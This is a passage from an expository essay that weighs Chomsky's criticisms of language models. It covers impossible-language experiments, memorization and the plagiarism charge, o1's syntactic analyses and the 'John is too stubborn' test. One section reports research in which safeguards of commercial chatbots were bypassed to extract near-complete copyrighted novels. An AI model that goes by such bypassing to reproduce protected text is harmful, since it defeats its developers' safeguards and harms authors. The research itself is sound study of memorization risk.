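That explanation strengthens an objection by the linguist Tim Hunter. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the control marker is next to the verb while the other marker is four words away. The networks might therefore have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. Human languages have many dependencies between distant words, but these dependencies are based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence, rather than on a count.

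Hunter proposes a fairer comparison, between the four-word rule and a phrase rule that puts the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is. The four-word rule gives "He clean it with a big S red broom", and the phrase rule gives "He clean it S with a big red broom". With a longer object, the phrase rule gives "He clean the bookshelf that is messy S", while the four-word rule would put the marker before "messy". Both rules separate the marker from the verb, but only the phrase rule follows the structure of the sentence. Building such a corpus is difficult because a program has to find the end of every object, and linguists disagree about some cases.

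Hunter is right about the counting experiment. It shows that at least some departures from English affect how well the networks learn, but it doesn't show that the networks have a bias toward rules based on phrases, which is the bias that matters most in Chomsky's theory. Information locality would produce the same result in a learner that didn't represent phrases at all.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a different objection. It argues that any learner will be slow with random or needlessly complicated material, so a language model's slowness there isn't evidence of a human-like bias. It counts the models' success with some impossible languages against them, because a good model of a person should fail where people fail. Futrell and Mahowald answer that Musso's participants succeeded too. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes success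 alone as the test, but it doesn't settle the matter because, as Hunter notes, a person in an experiment may solve a simple counting rule with faculties other than the one for language. The brain scans are consistent with that.

Both sides also rely on a list of impossible languages that nobody has fully justified. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues argue that linguists have no solid theory of what is impossible, and that Kallini and colleagues rank their languages in an arbitrary order. Smith and colleagues made a similar admission about Epun in 1993, warning that constructions linguists then considered impossible might later turn out to be commonplace.

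### Other languages, conflicting results

Kallini and colleagues used only English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the shuffling and full-reversal tests in twelve languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences. In eleven of the twelve, GPT-2 small had a lower average perplexity on the real language than on every altered version, at every stage of training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighboring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, though the difference was not statistically significant. In French, Italian and Portuguese, some of the gaps faded as training went on.

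Real and impossible languages were less clearly separated when Yang and colleagues compared all the languages together. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three. The researchers also tested noun phrases in orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". The networks predicted these at least as well as real orders, possibly because the program imposed one strict order where real speakers allow exceptions. However, networks trained on the real orders did better on a separate test of choosing between two sentences.

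In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) used nearly the same method and got a negative result. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language had the lower perplexity in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Swapping neighboring tokens made learning harder in eight of the nine languages. Reversing whole sentences, or swapping just the first and third tokens, made it harder in only two.

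Several design choices probably contributed to the conflict:

- A swap of two tokens leaves most of a sentence intact, and a full reversal keeps every pair of neighbors together. If locality is what makes a language easy for GPT-2, both changes should do little harm. The fixed shuffles that Yang and colleagues relied on break up neighbors much more.
- In the counting test, Ziv and colleagues added the same marker after every verb, so the network didn't have to remember whether the subject was singular or plural.
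- Kallini and colleagues trained five networks per language, and Yang and colleagues trained three. The computing time that Ziv and colleagues report, 81 hours at about an hour per network, implies one network for each of their 81 datasets. When two curves almost coincide, a single run can easily put the wrong one on top.
- Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces, while the others used tokenizers that break words into pieces. They also omitted the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training. That omission is a less likely cause, since Kallini and colleagues had found that changing this schedule didn't alter the ranking of their languages.

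Ziv and colleagues reply that a real learning bias shouldn't vanish when the training settings change. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the positive results. But their tally counts tiny and large differences equally, and it includes alterations that barely change the text. Their other finding, that altered Russian resembles Russian more than it resembles altered English, is weaker evidence against the networks. Languages differ in perplexity for many reasons, including how many forms each word has, so a learner could favor every real language over its altered versions and still produce this pattern.

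*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-2 small predicted natural language more accurately than two altered versions. Its final average prediction error was 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with an artificial negation rule and 1.81 on reversed text. Those gaps are large, but each figure comes from a single run. The result for reversed text also contrasts sharply with the near-ties that Ziv and colleagues found.

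### Larger models

All these experiments used a design from 2019. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues tested larger models on altered versions of a 10-million-word part of the BabyLM text. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered text than on its control, as a percentage.

| Altered English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
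|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed order for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every other token first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Reversed after a marker | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

The gap shrinks steadily from left to right, except for random order. Llama did very slightly better on fully reversed text than on the control. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models come to rely more on meaning than on grammar, and that the new results are closer to Chomsky's prediction than the earlier ones.

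The larger models, however, had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered versions. They are like adult English speakers learning a code based on English, or Musso's German speakers learning a few strange rules. The table therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of that earlier training. Testing Chomsky's claim at this size would require training a large model from scratch on an impossible language. The table does show that an already trained model can adapt to some impossible languages almost as well as to English.

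### Child-sized text and reading times

Researchers can also test Chomsky's claim of "nothing" without impossible languages. The BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched in 2023, invites researchers to train models on 100 million words or fewer and compare them on the same tests. The control networks of Kallini and colleagues had no grammar built in, yet they learned from this much text to make a verb's marker agree with its subject. If networks also learned harder constructions from this much text, that would undercut the poverty of the stimulus argument for those constructions.

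It wouldn't show that children learn them in the same way. A network can go over the same text many times, and it gets no conversation or visual input. Its 100 million words of training text are also far more than a three-year-old has heard, since hearing that many would take at least ten years at the rate Kodner and colleagues estimate. A network trained on 10 million words is a closer match for a small child.

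People tend to read more slowly at words they didn't expect, and Kallini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a word's surprisal in a language model correlates with how hard people find it to process. A good fit between surprisal and reading times is evidence that readers' expectations follow some of the same regularities as the model's. But the readers are adults who already know the language, so their reading times can't show how they learned it.

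In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023), Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models predicted text better but people's reading times worse. A likely reason is that large models were trained on so much text that they can predict rare words and names that still slow human readers down.

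## The plagiarism charge and the record of systems in use

A model that predicts a passage almost perfectly may simply have stored it. Chomsky's best-known phrase about ChatGPT, "high-tech plagiarism", suggests that the program does little more than store text. But he used the phrase for several different things, and the evidence differs for each.

### What Chomsky called plagiarism

The phrase "high-tech plagiarism" comes from Chomsky's interview about education with Thijmen Sprakel of the YouTube channel EduKitchen. *'High-tech plagiarism'* (Dhanrajani, 2023) reported it on 13 February, more than three weeks before the New York Times essay. According to My Modern Met's *Noam Chomsky Says ChatGPT Is a Form of "High-Tech Plagiarism"*, he said that ChatGPT was "basically high-tech plagiarism" and was undermining education. He was talking about students who hand in machine-written work. IBL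 News' *"ChatGPT is High Tech Plagiarism; It Undermines Education," Says Noam Chomsky* (2023) quotes him calling easier plagiarism "about the only contribution to education that I can think of". He blamed schools at least as much as students. He said that bored students will find a way around the work, whereas his own students at MIT were interested in it.

On Practical Wisdom, Chomsky applied the phrase to the models themselves. He said they scan enormous amounts of text and "put together from the materials they've scanned" something that looks roughly like a person's work. In the New York Times essay, he and his colleagues accused ChatGPT of "plagiarism and apathy and obviation" after it summarized the standard arguments on a moral question without taking a side.

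Chomsky's remarks contain three charges: that students pass off a machine's text as their own, that models reproduce their training text, and that models produce nothing new. The charge against students doesn't depend on how the models work, since a student who hands in a friend's original essay is cheating too. It also fits poorly with the charge that models copy. Chomsky complained that plagiarism would now be harder for programs to detect, but those programs mostly look for matches with existing text, so they would easily flag ChatGPT's text if it were usually copied.

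### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Lawyers are arguing over the same question. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits in which authors call language models giant copy machines, while technology companies say that the models contain only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with public parameters, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training.

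Their measure uses the same next-token probabilities as perplexity. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly:

P = p(w₅₁ | w₁, …, w₅₀) × p(w₅₂ | w₁, …, w₅₁) × … × p(w₁₀₀ | w₁, …, w₉₉)

P is usually tiny. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent, P is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if P was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. A model almost never predicts prose that well unless it has memorized the text. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

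Most of the models had not memorized most of the 200 books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely, which an average over all the books would not have shown. Cooper and colleagues extracted a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from it.

The rate also depends heavily on what researchers count. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that an older model, Llama 2 70B, reproduces 7.2 percent of the passages from *The Great Gatsby* word for word when it always picks the most likely token. Including passages that the model would reproduce only some of the time raises the figure to 20.9 percent.

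Companies add safeguards to their commercial systems to prevent this kind of copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. None of the four is still its developer's latest. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original nearly exactly. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered.

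| System | Developer | Share of the book | Did the researchers bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tested the four systems on a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in their training text, and none could continue even its opening. The systems had therefore memorized the other books rather than guessed their text well.

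So the charge of copying is true of some models and some books. But the table shows close to the worst case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, and they mainly reported the run that recovered the most text. Even so, most of their tests recovered 10 percent of a book or less. They also used different settings for each system, so the figures can't be used to rank the four systems. And since they set out to recover particular books, their rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot copies when someone asks it an ordinary question.

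Counting exact matches also misses some borrowing that a teacher would object to. George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* has the sentence "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood". GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees, tall and gaunt", and Martin also describes the shadow as tall and gaunt. Ahmed and colleagues rightly don't count this as extraction, but readers would accuse a novelist who published it of plagiarism. A low rate of exact copying is therefore not enough to refute the charge.

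### New sentences and new problems

Taken literally, the charge that models produce nothing new is trivially false, because even a toy grammar about dogs, cats and rats can produce sentences that nobody has written before. It matters more whether a model can apply what it has learned to a problem that its training text doesn't solve.

Kodner and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which ChatGPT gave a stock explanation of Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" but didn't apply it, much like a student who has copied an answer. Its own examples all copied the original's pattern of two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb. One was "blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly", which isn't nonsense in the same way, because something can be both blue and glittery. This case is probably the best support for Chomsky's charge of plagiarism.

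OpenAI's o1, a later model from 2024, did much better on a harder test of the same kind. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, updated 2025), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes asked o1, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to analyze language as a linguist does. Only o1 worked through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. To rule out memorized answers, the researchers wrote 90 new sentences and invented 30 small sets of words, each following a rule about sounds. Three linguistics graduate students graded the answers, and an answer counted as correct if at least two accepted it.

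| Task | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the structures of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw the structure of a sentence with nested phrases | 87% | about 36% |
| Show where a displaced word or phrase belongs | 93% | 20–27% |
| Say where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 63% | under 14% |

One of the ambiguous sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted someone to expel another woman. The model o1 drew a correct structure for each reading. It also analyzed "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", which nests clauses like the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog, and correctly inserted another clause. People almost never write such sentences, so o1 can't have relied on having seen many of them.

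The invented languages are a stricter test, because no text about them existed. In one of them, consonants such as "f" and "s" become long between vowels, and o1 worked out this rule from a list of 40 made-up words.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only reassembles what it has scanned, but they don't show that it can come up with a new theory. The models learned to draw these diagrams from linguists' writing, using a framework that grew out of Chomsky's own work. Beguš and colleagues leave open whether a model could find theoretical solutions that no linguist has thought of. Thirty items per task is a small sample. But o1 is now an old model, and its scores are best read as a minimum for what this kind of system can do.

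### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

Chomsky and colleagues made one prediction about ChatGPT that anyone could check. They wrote that such programs "may well" misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" because the programs can't explain the rules of English syntax. The sentence means that other people can't talk to John because they can't reason with him. The misreading is that John refuses to talk to other people. "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" adds only one word, but there John is the one who would talk.

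They expected the mistake because they thought a program would reason by analogy. "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate", which means he ate something. A program that treated "talk to Bill" the same way would conclude that the sentence without "Bill" is about John talking to someone.

On the day the essay appeared, a user of the discussion site MetaFilter put the sentence to ChatGPT and posted the answer in the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT correctly answered that it was "difficult or impossible to communicate with John because of his stubbornness". The education writer Stephen Downes also reported that ChatGPT "handles the task just fine" when he recommended the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reply to the essay. Aaronson compared people like Chomsky to those who dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993, and wrote that language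 models had "massively illuminated" at least one component of the human language faculty.

The prediction failed in these tries, but they are weak evidence about grammar. *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, a defense of the essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, points out that ChatGPT was so erratic that single examples prove little for either side. The sentence's meaning is also easy to guess. Anyone who knows what "stubborn" means can work out, without analyzing the syntax, that John is hard to talk to. Chomsky had also used the example in print since the 1980s, so ChatGPT may have been trained on explanations of it. "Mary is too shy to talk to" would be a better test, because the meaning of "shy" favors the wrong reading.

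Beguš and colleagues came closer to such a test when they asked models where a displaced word or phrase belongs. In "When do you think she will arrive?", for example, "when" belongs with "arrive", and o1 marked its original position at the end of the sentence. GPT-4, which came out shortly after the essay, got only 20 percent of these sentences right. Chomsky and colleagues were therefore roughly right that the programs of early 2023 couldn't explain English syntax, at least as a linguist would, but wrong to treat this as one of the "ineradicable defects" of machine learning.

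### The conversation about Mars

The essay's moral criticism of ChatGPT rests largely on one conversation. Co-author Jeffrey Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for people. ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal perspective. When he asked whether its moral indifference was immoral, it replied that the people who design, train and use an AI are responsible for keeping it in line with their principles. Chomsky and colleagues likened this reply to the "just following orders" defense. They concluded that such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint" and will either say anything at all or take no position.

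The conversation is poor evidence that ChatGPT can't balance creativity with constraint. Chomsky and his colleagues write that its programmers had restricted what it could contribute to controversial discussions. If so, its refusal to take a side reflects the company's decision, and the underlying model might have answered differently. Their conclusion is also hard to test, because they don't describe what a good balance would look like. They could attribute a bold answer to a lack of constraint and a cautious one to a lack of creativity.

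Their more modest forecast, that developers would keep struggling to make their programs both inventive and acceptable, has held up better. Two and a half years later, Ahmed and colleagues could still get most of a copyrighted novel from two leading systems without bypassing any safeguards.

### Why better performance doesn't settle the matter

Tests like these can refute claims about what language models can't do, but not Chomsky's claim that the models don't explain the human mind. In an email that Marcus published, Chomsky argued that if the models get better at language, this "only reveals more clearly their fundamental and irremediable flaws", because they will get better at impossible languages too. Only experiments with impossible languages can test that prediction.

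Marcus similarly argues that correct behavior can come about in many ways. A broken clock is right twice a day, but nobody thinks it understands time. Psychologists who want to know what is going on inside a mind therefore look at its errors and how it copes with new cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objected that errors prove less than critics think. ChatGPT had said four when asked how many legs are on the rear left side of a cat. Hinton put the same question to a young man with a learning disability, who also said four, and asked whether anyone would conclude that the man understood nothing.

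Both arguments apply to the sentence about John. ChatGPT's correct answer doesn't show that it had a speaker's grammar, and an error wouldn't have ruled out its having some grammar. The new sentences and invented languages that Beguš and colleagues used are better evidence because they test performance on new cases, as Marcus asks. The success of o1 suggests that it had learned something about the structure of English.

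Futrell and Mahowald take a similar view in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, and they object to some of the tests that critics set. In one, the experimenters asked models to pretend that "glart" was both a word for a group of alien creatures and a verb meaning "to please". Futrell and Mahowald consider that an unreasonable standard, and they reject the conclusion that a model has no grammar if it doesn't analyze every sentence as a person would.
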